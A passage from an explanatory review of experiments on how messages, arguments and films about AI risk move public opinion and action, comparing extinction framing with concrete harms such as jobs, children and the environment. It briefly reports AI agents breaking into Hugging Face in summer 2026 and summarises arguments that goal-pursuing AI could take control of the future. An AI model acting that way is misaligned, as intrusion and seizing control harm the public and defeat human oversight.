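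The other test had a more encouraging result. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks people about their circumstances, invents an event set in their own lives and helps them write the story, suggesting phrases as they type. In one experiment, with 1,007 Americans, those using the system on the main topic imagined waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 participants, they imagined a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their day. Comparison groups read a story by an expert on the same topic, or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

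Writing about the risk made it feel closer by almost the same amount in both experiments. But compared with people who had read the expert's story, those who wrote increased their policy support by 0.54 standard deviations for satellite security and only 0.16 for science funding. The effects tended to be larger among people who knew little about the issue, perhaps because they had fewer settled opinions. Ashkinaze and colleagues also used a longer and more sensitive set of questions in the satellite experiment, which may explain some of the difference.

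The As-If Machine may have succeeded where the letters failed because participants wrote the story themselves, or because most parents had made up their minds about climate change long before. Its success was also more limited, because participants said they would oppose cuts to satellite security but nobody asked them to do anything about it.

### Fear, anger and hope

Goldwert's team also counted how many participants wrote a letter to their representative, which the researchers then delivered. The table gives the approximate share who wrote in favour of climate action after some of the messages, converted from the odds the team reported.

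| Main appeal | What participants saw or did | Wrote a letter for climate action |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | A video about tying knots | 34% |
| Patriotism | A text on protecting the American way of life | 39% |
| Hope | Past successes and the pleasures of joining in | 38% |
| Hope and anger | Stories of a corrupt senator and of residents who win a ban on dirty fuel | 38% |
| Anger | News that more and more Americans are angry about inaction | 37% |
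| Fear, with a solution | Disasters striking children and the poor, which joint action can prevent | 37% |
| Guilt | America's large share of responsibility for emissions | 31% |
| Concern for a child | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future | 30% |

Appeals to hope, anger and fear differed in effect by about a percentage point, well within the margin of error. Guilt did not help, and people who had just written to a child were less likely to write to a politician, possibly because they were tired of writing.

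Hope did better on the broader scores. The fear message raised public awareness less and produced no clear gain in political action. Madalina Vlasceanu, who led the research, told The Stanford Daily (*Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds*, 2026) that she had long assumed people needed scaring, but that "it doesn't work" for collective action. But in her own data, the fear message prompted about as many letters as hope did when it came with a solution.

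Fear seems to work best for getting people to notice a message, pass it on, or take a single protective step. It is less reliable when the task is long or the remedy depends on other people. Anger may suit politics better, because it is directed at someone who could behave differently. *What motivates people to defend science*, a study of the 2017 March for Science, found that people who felt more capable of taking part tended to be angrier and less afraid. The study can't show whether feeling capable made people angry or anger made them feel capable. Anger can also deepen party divisions and provoke attacks on the people it is aimed at.

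In follow-up experiments, hopeful appeals did better when they combined evidence that campaigns work with the promise of good feelings than when they used either alone. Further analysis suggested that most of the effect came from a stronger belief that action can succeed. A cheerful film that gave viewers no reason to think they could succeed would therefore leave out the more important part.

### Where AI risk differs

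About four-fifths of the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected concerned health, where the person who acts is often the person who benefits. A smoker can quit and a parent can fit a filter to a tap, but nobody can take a comparable step against an AI system that a company is training elsewhere. Only 13 samples concerned the environment or society. Their average effect was 0.24, close to the overall figure but much less certain.

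Nearly everything people can do about AI is collective, such as writing to a politician, joining a group, marching or voting, so the experiments on climate advocacy are a better guide than those on smoking. Vlasceanu told Stanford that when people change their own habits they mostly choose what is easy, but when they act with others they want to do what will work. This is the finding most likely to carry over to AI, but AI campaigners have fewer victories to point to. Goldwert's message could credit activists with helping to win a major American climate law, while ControlAI has won signatures in the British Parliament but not yet a law. A campaigner who promised more than this would risk losing the trust of anyone who checked.

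Making the message more frightening is unlikely to solve the problem. Most Americans already say they are worried that AI could threaten human survival, and in the health experiments, raising fear from moderate to high had no added effect. The comparison is loose, because someone who tells a pollster they are "somewhat concerned" may feel very little. But the Minnesota truck driver was already afraid and saw nothing he could do, and under Witte's model, people in that position are likely to turn away.

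The extinction frame has one advantage under that model, because a threat to everyone obviously includes the listener. But people also have to believe the danger could arrive in their lifetime, and a speaker who describes only how terrible it would be gives them no reason to think so. In the health experiments, messages that stressed severity alone improved attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour.

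It is harder to say whether gloomy messages about AI would backfire with doubters, as they did on climate policy. Climate change has divided people for decades, and many doubters have come to expect and resent such messages. AI is newer, and many voters on both sides already see it as dangerous, so the hostile audience may be smaller. The As-If Machine also changed more minds on satellite security than on science funding, which its designers consider more polarising. This suggests that views on AI may be easier to move than views on the climate, though that advantage would shrink as the parties took sides.

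## Experiments with messages about AI risk

Two studies tested which AI harms make people most ready to act, and extinction came last in both. Other experiments found that warnings of catastrophe make people take the danger more seriously, at least for a few minutes. Campaigners who want to lead with jobs or children cite the two comparisons, but the other experiments could be cited in favor of leading with extinction.

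### Eighteen messages in competition

In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation compared messages about extinction with messages about several concrete harms. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 short messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They asked 1,063 Americans from online panels which messages were most and least likely to get them to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative.

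The method is called maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most compelling and the least compelling. Across all 1,063 respondents, this came to 63,780 showings, or about 3,540 per message. To score a message in the simplest way, an analyst subtracts the number of times people picked it as least compelling from the number of times they picked it as most compelling, then divides by the number of times it was shown.

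If people had picked at random, each message would have been chosen as best about 885 times and as worst about 885 times, for a score of zero. If they had instead picked a message about jobs as best 1,300 times and as worst 500 times, its score would have been (1,300 − 500) ÷ 3,540, or 0.23. This method has an advantage over asking people to rate each message, because a respondent who likes every message still has to choose.

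Jobs scored highest on average, followed by children, and existential risk scored lowest. The three messages about children did about equally well, so wording mattered least for that theme. According to the paper's summary, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The theme of a message mattered more than the technique. In messages about jobs and children, a plain statement of the risk worked better than an appeal to consensus, a reference to what other people think or vivid storytelling. One message told a very short story about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made the user doubt what was real. It did badly enough to lower the average for mental health messages. These results suggest that emotional storytelling is not automatically more persuasive,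 although a single sentence leaves very little room for a story.

A ranking like this shows how the messages compare with each other, not whether any of them persuades people. Respondents chose a worst message each time they chose a best one, so the scores of all 18 must average zero. Some would have scored above zero and others below it even if all of them would have moved people to sign petitions, or none would have. Respondents were also predicting their own reactions, which people do poorly. Before the trial of Extinction Rebellion's adverts, people said that a gentle approach would motivate them, but the blunt adverts did better.

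The ranking also cannot show why extinction did badly. The scores would look the same whether people rejected the message out of fear, found it far-fetched, or cared more about their jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues present the test as validation of their argument about the psychology of death and distance, but they concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these psychological mechanisms operate in the case of AI.

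### A randomised trial in Britain

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring persuasion. In a trial published in March 2026, it randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms, eleven in all, and then measured how willing they were to act. It registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick flattering results afterwards. Participants could also sign a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter did.

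The Lab combined measures of willingness to act into an index, on which environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Since the most mobilising harm scored exactly 100, the numbers are best read as relative to that harm. A score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of readers were ready to act. Nor does it show that environmental harm was seven times as effective as extinction, because this kind of scale can exaggerate or understate differences.

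Harms that rank close together in the index may also be in the wrong order. If the Lab divided its participants evenly, about 315 read about each harm. With groups of that size and a signing rate of around a quarter, chance could easily produce a gap of six or seven percentage points between two equally effective harms. The difference between the top and bottom of the index is therefore more informative than the exact order in the middle.

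People who felt angry after reading were more likely to act, as were those who felt close to the harm or cared about the people it affected. People who felt anxious, afraid or fatalistic were not. The Lab chose which harm people read about but not how they felt, so these are correlations. But they are consistent with the advantage of messages about environmental harm. A data centre that drains a town's water is nearby and has an owner to be angry with, and the council can refuse it permission. A reader who learns that a future machine may kill everyone has nobody nearby to be angry with and no obvious decision to oppose.

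### Where the two tests agree and clash

The extinction frame came last in two countries, in tests whose methods have different weaknesses, which is stronger evidence than either test alone. But both tests gave members of the general public a short text in a survey, so they do not show how the frame would do in a film, a sermon or an hour's conversation.

The tests gave different results for messages about jobs, which ranked first in the United States but scored only 58 in Britain. Seismic's own focus groups suggest why. Trippenbach and colleagues report that participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone with those views could choose a message about jobs as the most compelling of four and still do nothing political about it. The results may therefore differ because the American ranking measured how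 much a subject matters to people, while the British trial measured whether it makes them want to act.

The results may also differ partly because the tests compared different messages. Seismic's six themes didn't include the environment, the harm that won in Britain, so jobs were never tested against it. Social Change Lab tested damage to relationships but not the case that worries many parents most, a child attached to a chatbot. The two winning messages haven't been tested against each other, so a campaigner can't conclude from these tests whether water or children would bring out more people.

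In the British trial, reading about AI in warfare raised people's concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did, which complicates the case against talking about catastrophe. Perhaps readers could see how automated weapons might lead to disaster, whereas the claim that AI could end humanity left out the steps in between. If so, the extinction frame may be less effective partly because it usually omits those steps.

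Both organisations have a stake in the subject. Seismic exists to raise public concern about AI, and it recommends the concrete-harm frame. Social Change Lab sought money for its research on Manifund, a website where donors fund such proposals, and promised results that AI safety campaigners and funders could "use immediately". Social Change Lab's founder had worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, so a sceptic has reason to examine closely the finding that environmental harm came first. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but it does not prevent bias in the choice of what each group read. An unusually good text about water and a dull one about extinction could produce the same index.

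### What warnings of extinction do to other worries

Critics of the AI safety community have long complained that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American. Some participants saw five news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, each with the story's opening lines. Others saw headlines about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines to read like the New York Times, so that the sets would differ in content rather than style.

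The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one point. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they also slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms.

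In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. The evidence favours the claim in their title, but is a little weaker than the title suggests.

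The result is more credible because it didn't come from people with an interest in presenting AI as an extinction risk. Hoes referred dismissively to "sci-fi doom" when announcing it. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong essay, objected strongly to the phrase but pointed out that any bias Hoes had would have run against the finding. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

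Whichever headlines they had seen, participants in the third experiment nevertheless thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so within ten years. A few alarming headlines changed how concerned people were about catastrophe, but not how they ranked their worries. This is consistent with the two mobilisation tests, since a message can make people more concerned about extinction and still be less effective than a message about something they consider more probable.

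Longer texts can change other opinions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and were less confident that testing can make AI systems safe. The result on loss of human control was inconclusive. The researchers asked different questions about control before and after the reading, which made a small change harder to detect.

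The loss of confidence in testing could be a problem for campaigners. Many of them want governments to require safety tests before a company releases a powerful system, and a reader who thinks tests don't work may see little point in such a law. Fear appeals in other fields have a similar problem when people doubt that the proposed response will work.

The main part of the experiment tested style. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of chatbots or of systems that recommend films and products. Half of the texts described the systems in human terms, as thinking and deciding, and the others avoided such language. The wording had little or no effect on readers' opinions. Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style, as Seismic also found when it compared themes with techniques. But human-sounding verbs are only one feature of style, and using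 them does not make a dull article interesting.

### Stories with a victim

The best direct evidence for emotional messages about AI comes from a study that Tabi Ward led for an honours thesis. Ward's team wrote short stories about several risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one that followed an individual victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. The researchers measured concern about AI risks among 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia before and after they read one of the stories.

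Every story raised concern, and the versions with a victim raised it more. Readers also found those versions more vivid, and the team attributed their larger effect to this vividness in a statistical analysis. The analysis is only suggestive, because the team varied whether a story had a victim and did not vary vividness independently. A story about one person may also raise more concern because it is easier to follow or seems more relevant.

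Ward's study shows that a named victim can make a text about AI more alarming. The failed attempt to repeat the famous experiment on donations for a hungry girl in Mali does not necessarily contradict this, because it measured donations, while Ward's readers only had to report their concern. Ward's study leaves open whether alarmed readers would also give money or an evening's work if asked.

The most compelling version was about someone harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. The other stories drew on news reports, but this one was invented and set in the future. It suggests that writers can invent a victim to answer the objection that nobody can name one for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Readers accepted the story at least enough to be worried by it. But a nerve agent is a much more familiar danger than a machine with its own goals, and a person has to decide to use it.

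### How far plain argument moves people

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tested dry argument in informal polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round (*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*). Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one argument, said how compelling it was, and gave their estimate again.

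The arguments were condensed versions of the community's own. One of them, as given in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, is that people will build AI systems that pursue goals by themselves, but won't work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare. On this argument, the systems will be competent enough to achieve their goals, so they will end up controlling the future, and it will go badly for people.

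In the main round, 20 percent of participants raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, from 24 percent. AI Impacts also included a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates. Ratings of how compelling an argument is are therefore a poor guide to whether it changes people's minds, which is another reason for caution about Seismic's ranking.

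Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control did best, for instance that AI would give people catastrophic tools or make change too fast to manage. Arguments about AI systems as a new and hostile kind of agent did less well. The appeal to expert opinion, on which the community has relied heavily in public, did worst. One reader of the results suggested that the experts' figure reassured the typical participant. In the argument, experts put substantial credence, such as 5 percent, on extinction, but the typical participant had already said 11 percent.

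The arguments did worse in the first round, when AI Impacts listed counterarguments beneath each one. 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. The sample was tiny, but outside the experiment, people who hear a warning about AI will usually hear somebody dismiss it as well.

A pilot by Noah Wilson, an advocate of public outreach, seems to show much larger effects. A hundred Americans each read one of four short texts about catastrophic risk, spending about three minutes on average. Afterward, 79 percent said they had become more concerned. The texts were an account of experts' fears, an explanation of how AI systems can take their goals too literally, an analogy about superintelligence and a story about people gradually losing control. The story scored highest, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

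Wilson's results differ from those of AI Impacts largely because the researchers asked different questions. Wilson asked people after the reading whether it had made them more concerned, so participants who wanted to please him could guess the answer he hoped for. AI Impacts asked for the same estimate twice and counted people as persuaded only if they changed it. Wilson also had no control group, and his first 20 participants were friends and family. His pilot is therefore weak evidence that three minutes of reading changes minds.

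### An hour at Harvard

The most impressive figure for plain argument comes from a public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could kill everyone. He then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a physicist who raised objections collected beforehand from colleagues and others. Soares also took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median estimate of the danger rose from 50 to 70 percent.

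Much of that jump came from the format of the answers. People chose among seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent and 60 to 80 percent, and the researchers converted each range to its midpoint. When the middle answer moved up one range, the median rose by 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 went up and 6 went down.

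The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. These groups are too small to establish a pattern, but if it holds elsewhere, a campaign would gain more from reaching new audiences than from repeating its message to existing followers.

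This self-selected audience also differed from the public in its views on AI risk. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70 percent of American voters agreed with the same statement, as did only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The before-and-after comparison also leaves out about half of the 180 attendees, who skipped one or both surveys. Those who stayed and answered the second survey may have liked the talk more than those who left early.

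Soares also co-wrote the paper about his event. The survey was anonymous, which helps, but an audience that has just spent an hour with a persuasive speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him. The study had no follow-up survey a week later and no comparison group that heard a lecture on something else.

The event is still a useful comparison with the first AI Impacts poll, which listed counterarguments. Both groups encountered objections as well as arguments, but more poll participants lowered their estimates than raised them, while at Harvard more people raised theirs. Apart from the audience, the most likely reason for the difference is that Soares could answer objections, whereas the poll's printed counterarguments went unanswered. A reader of the poll results suggested following each counterargument with a reply. ControlAI's staff could also answer objections when they met politicians.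 The success of analytical argument may depend less on whether its tone is dry or emotional than on whether somebody is there to answer the listener's doubts, which is hard to arrange for millions of people.

### The dispute over what to say first

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to turn public pressure over concrete harms into laws that also reduce catastrophic risks. For example, after a chatbot contributes to a teenager's suicide, legislators might require independent audits, safety testing before release, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help with more dangerous systems. They compare this to how separate worries about air, wildlife and energy eventually merged into environmental policy.

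They admit that the second step may fail. Legislators could respond to an outcry about chatbots with age limits and parental controls, and stop there. California's record in 2025 fits either view. In one session it passed a law on companion chatbots and another that requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. That timing doesn't show that concern about chatbots led to the second law. The governor had vetoed a stronger bill the year before, which would have required safety testing before release.

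Messages about concrete harms can also recruit people who reject the claim that AI could cause human extinction. One Effective Altruism Forum member wrote that the arguments for extinction were wrong, and ruled out ever joining a movement devoted to it, but was willing to join one against plainly visible harms. Supporters of this approach often compare turnout for the two kinds of campaign. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people to its largest protest in London in February 2026. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project did not go ahead.

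The comparison overstates the data centre's power to mobilise people, because signing a petition takes a minute and a march takes an afternoon. The residents were also trying to win one local decision, whereas the marchers in London wanted to restrain an entire industry. The difference in participation therefore partly reflects efficacy, the belief that taking part can change the outcome. An extinction campaign with an equally winnable demand might do better than PauseAI's marches suggest.

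People who want to lead with extinction doubt that recruits who join for another reason will ever come to care about it, though they don't claim that it tests well in surveys. A campaigner who spent about a year at PauseAI once expected recruits to make that shift, much as people who give up meat for the sake of the environment often come to care about animals. The campaigner changed their mind after seeing that nobody took up PauseAI's material when the organisers of a Facebook group of some 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared it, and that media campaigns about copyright attracted little attention. The campaigner concluded that the group should put the threat of extinction first in everything it does, even when it protests about something else.

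This is one person's account, but it concerns a group that advocates of artist-led campaigns might expect to win over easily. The artists had a grievance against AI companies and were already organised, but they did not necessarily want to join a campaign about human survival. The attempt may also have failed for more ordinary reasons, such as a badly worded post or the tendency of online groups to ignore most posts.

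In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares argues that people are more likely to take a warning about extinction seriously when the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious threat, and that a speaker who seems embarrassed invites them to treat the idea as shameful. If that's right, surveys understate how persuasive the extinction frame can be, because respondents read the message instead of hearing someone say it. The claim is plausible, and researchers could easily test it by filming the same actor giving the same warning confidently and apologetically, then comparing the audiences' reactions. None of the experiments described here did so.

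A campaigner who mainly fears extinction but talks only about electricity bills hides their real motive from the people they recruit. Those recruits may resent it when they find out, and opponents have an incentive to tell them. Campaigners avoid this problem if they sincerely care about both issues, as many people do, or if they say plainly how one leads to the other.

The experiments bear on this dispute only indirectly. Hoes and Gilardi showed that worry about extinction doesn't crowd out worry about present harms, so campaigners who lead with extinction needn't fear undermining their allies. The PauseAI campaigner, however, doubts that concern about present harms leads to concern about extinction, and Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about present harms were not designed to recruit anyone. The most relevant evidence is the British trial's finding about warfare, which suggests that some other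 harms can lead people towards concern about extinction within a few minutes, though war resembles extinction much more than job loss does.

In a direct test, researchers would recruit people to a mailing list through different frames, such as jobs, children and extinction, and send all of them the same material for a year. The researchers would then see which groups still opened the messages, what each group believed about extinction and whether its members wrote to their representatives about it. A campaign with a large list could do this cheaply.

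The two frames are closer in practice than in argument. PauseAI protested against what it saw as Google DeepMind's breach of safety commitments made at an international summit in Seoul. This gave it a specific, recent wrong to point to, and its speeches and signs explained that the broken promise mattered because the technology could cause human extinction. Several of the results above favour this kind of message. People responded best to arguments in which humans misuse AI or lose control of events, to a story about a nerve agent and to an account of AI in war, all of which give the audience a chain of events to follow.

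However, leading with human misuse has its own drawback. More Americans already fear misuse than fear AI agents acting alone, and supporters who share that fear might be satisfied with a law that lets only trustworthy people control powerful AI. Most of the AI safety community believes that nobody can control it safely until someone has solved the technical problem.

### Results from before the summer of 2026

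Where dates are known, the fieldwork for these findings ended before July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Few of the tests in the table have published results about people's behavior.

| Study | Fieldwork | Participants | Main outcome | Reported real actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | February to June 2024 | 10,800 | Ratings of AI's harms and benefits | No |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | October 2025 | 1,063 | Ranking of messages | No |
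| Social Change Lab | Published March 2026 | 3,467 | Willingness to act | Yes, a petition |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | March 2026 | 89 | Estimated chance of catastrophe | No |
| Hou and colleagues | January to May 2026 | 97 read about catastrophe | Opinions about AI | No |

The summer's incidents could have helped the extinction frame, since readers who once found loss of control far-fetched may now find it less so. If the frame did badly in Britain because it lacked a believable chain of events, those incidents provide part of one. Rankings also change with the news. Social Change Lab noticed more anger about child safety in participants' comments during the week when the press was full of stories about people using the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs.

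But there are reasons to expect that the order held. The incidents gave the public no new way to act. In the British trial, anger, closeness and concern for others were associated with action, and by the autumn the fight over data centres gave people more reason to feel all three than it had in the spring. By September, so many people were already concerned about extinction that there were fewer left for a new warning to worry.

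The politicisation of AI is the change that should trouble campaigners most. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and counted how many signed petitions on Change.org. They concluded that politicising AI makes it less likely to mobilise people. At the time, the main parties had hardly taken positions on the subject. By November 2026, American candidates of both parties were campaigning on it, and liberals had become much more worried than conservatives about the end of humanity. Some people who would once have heard a message about AI risk as a warning about technology may now hear it as the other side's opinion, whichever harm it puts first.

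## Films, fiction and art about catastrophe

A film can hold people's attention for two hours, while the messages in those experiments took only a few minutes to read. Researchers have surveyed the audiences of several films about catastrophe. Most of the films raised concern for at least a few weeks, but there is much less evidence that they changed what people did. *The Day After*, the 1983 television film that campaigners cite most often, had much less effect on public opinion than its reputation suggests.

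### How a story persuades

In 2000 the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock argued that people absorbed in a story are less likely to object to claims as they read than people reading a leaflet. They called this absorption narrative transportation, a state in which attention, mental images and feelings all centre on the events of the story. Transported readers also become attached to the characters, and both effects make them more likely to accept what the story implies.

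Green and Brock tested whether absorption in a story affects readers' beliefs, using a story about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. The more absorbed readers were, the more they agreed with what the story implied, for instance that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. More absorbed readers also noticed fewer passages that seemed false. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference. In the last experiment, with 258 people, instructions that distracted readers from the plot reduced both absorption and agreement, which suggests that absorption helped cause the agreement.

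The example also illustrates Scott Alexander's objection to rhetoric, that it works as well for false claims as for true ones. One killing is almost no evidence of how dangerous psychiatric patients are, yet readers absorbed in the story drew a conclusion from it.

Kurt Braddock and James Dillard combined the results of many experiments in 2016 and found that stories shifted beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The effects were modest, with correlations of about 0.2, and came from comparisons with people who had not been exposed to a story. Simon Zebregs and colleagues (2015) compared stories with statistics in health messages and found that statistics did more to change beliefs and attitudes, while stories did more to change intentions. A campaigner might therefore use figures to establish that a danger exists and a story to get people to act on it.

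### *The Day After* and public opinion

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, in which a nuclear war destroys Kansas City and radiation sickens the survivors in nearby Lawrence. Between 80 and 100 million people watched. In the CNN article *How ‘The Day After’ brought Americans together*, Lowry writes that the film "almost surely contributed to hastening the end of the Cold War". Trippenbach and colleagues list it among the films that made an issue more salient and mobilised the public.

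ABC had announced the film well in advance, so researchers had time to prepare and carried out dozens of studies. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed them. After the broadcast, people thought about nuclear war more often and pictured a bleaker aftermath, with less food and fewer survivors. But people who had not watched also thought about it more, which suggests that much of the effect came from the publicity. The effect faded after several weeks.

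More than a dozen studies tested whether the film changed the policies people wanted, and none found that it did. There was little room for change, since 77 percent of Americans already supported a freeze on nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union joined. The film also took no position on policy and did not address what viewers could do.

*The Day After* may have helped President Ronald Reagan, whom many of the film's admirers opposed. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, surveyed Americans by telephone before and after the broadcast, on the same evening. The film did not transform views on nuclear weapons, but support for Reagan rose. One possible reason is that his secretary of state, George Shultz, appeared on ABC immediately afterwards. Shultz said the film showed that nuclear war was unacceptable, and that American policy had rested on this idea for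 decades (Overpeck, 2012, *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*).

The evidence that the film mobilised people is mixed, and the anti-nuclear movement did more to promote the film than the film did to create the movement. Fiske found that people contacted anti-nuclear groups after the film, mainly for information, but that the government did not receive a flood of calls or letters. Overpeck, however, reports that White House operators needed a day to count the calls. He also describes a vigil in Lawrence that drew more than 500 people, though a local peace group had organised it. Hundreds of thousands had already marched in New York 17 months before the film.

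Trippenbach and colleagues base their claim on Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, who questioned the same households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war became more salient, and people, especially viewers, became more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities. But the study measured intentions rather than actions, and it also found that people became less confident that their own political actions could help prevent a war. Fiske's review found no change in this confidence, so the drop is uncertain. If it was real, the film weakened a belief Fiske found typical of anti-nuclear activists, that citizens could help prevent nuclear war.

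### *The Day After* and Reagan

Reagan saw *The Day After* about six weeks before the public did. In his diary entry for 10 October 1983, he called it "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". Writers who credit the film with changing his policy often quote these words, but less often quote his conclusion that America must do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war", even though having a deterrent was already his policy.

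Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, describes a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy, but attributes it to the events of that whole autumn, including the film. In September the Soviet air force shot down a Korean airliner, and in early November the Soviet military nearly mistook a NATO exercise for a nuclear attack. Either event could have frightened Reagan without the film.

Overpeck found that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy. Reagan still insisted on placing new missiles in Europe, and he sped up research into missile defence. More than a year passed before the United States and the Soviet Union resumed talks on nuclear arms. The 1987 treaty that the film's admirers often cite banned a whole class of nuclear missiles, but Reagan's "zero option" for those missiles dates from 1981, according to the National Security Archive.

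The film may still have strengthened Reagan's wish to avoid a war. If so, it worked by influencing one powerful viewer rather than by creating public demand, and a private screening would have had the same effect.

### *The Day After Tomorrow*

In Roland Emmerich's 2004 disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow*, global warming shuts down an ocean current and brings on a new ice age within days. Anthony Leiserowitz conducted the largest study of its American audience, surveying the public a week before the release and again three weeks after it. He later reported that 83 percent of people who had seen the film were concerned about global warming, compared with 72 percent of those who had not. He concludes that a film can have a social impact "at scale".

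By Leiserowitz's figures, about 10 percent of Americans saw the film in cinemas, so even if it caused the entire 11-point gap, it would have raised concern across the country by only about one point. Some of the gap probably existed beforehand, because people choose which films to see. Leiserowitz adjusted for politics and demographics, but two people of the same age and party can still differ in how much they care about the climate. The original article, *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), reports that Americans said they were concerned about global warming but gave it low priority. They later responded to AI in much the same way.

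In two European studies, some cinemagoers thought climate change or its extreme effects less likely after watching *The Day After Tomorrow*. For *Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004), 1,118 people in six German cities filled in questionnaires before and after the film. The share who thought climate change "very probable" fell from 42 to 26 percent, but most of those who changed their answer moved only to "rather probable", so few became sceptics. In Britain, *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006) found that viewers became more concerned about climate change but thought extreme events less likely to result from it.

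Reusswig and colleagues suggest that the audience had expected slow warming and was confused when the film showed an ice age. They admit that this is speculative, but it fits a third survey, in which Andrew Balmford and colleagues at Cambridge asked cinema-goers how they would spend an imaginary $1,000. People who had seen the film wanted to spend more on reducing emissions but understood the science less well, according to Inkstain's *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004).

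Reusswig and colleagues found that the German viewers were still willing to act. Eighty-two percent took the film's message to be that people should save the climate to avoid a disaster, and only 10 percent thought it meant that nothing could be done. The British viewers were also strongly motivated, but *Does tomorrow ever come?* concludes that the public lacked information about what to do.

The German team also telephoned a small group about four weeks later, by which time some of the film's effects had gone. The table shows about a hundred people's answers to a question about measures to protect the climate.

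| Opinion of effective climate measures | Before the film | Just after | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| They would overtax the economy | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| They are expensive but necessary and affordable | 55 | 67 | 46 |
| They are not all that expensive | 41 | 29 | 52 |

The film seems to have persuaded some people that protecting the climate would require sacrifice, but a month later the group was more optimistic on this point than it had been at the start. The study had no control group, and people may answer differently on the telephone, so the reversal may have had little to do with the film. Either way, a questionnaire at the cinema exit would have given a misleading idea of what viewers thought a month later.

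Public interest was also brief. Leiserowitz and Philip Solomon Hart found that interest in global warming, measured by website visits, was higher from 10 days before the film's release to 19 days after it. Two organisations that opened their sites on the release date missed the first week. Anyone who hopes to recruit supporters through a film should therefore have something ready for them before it opens.

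### *An Inconvenient Truth*

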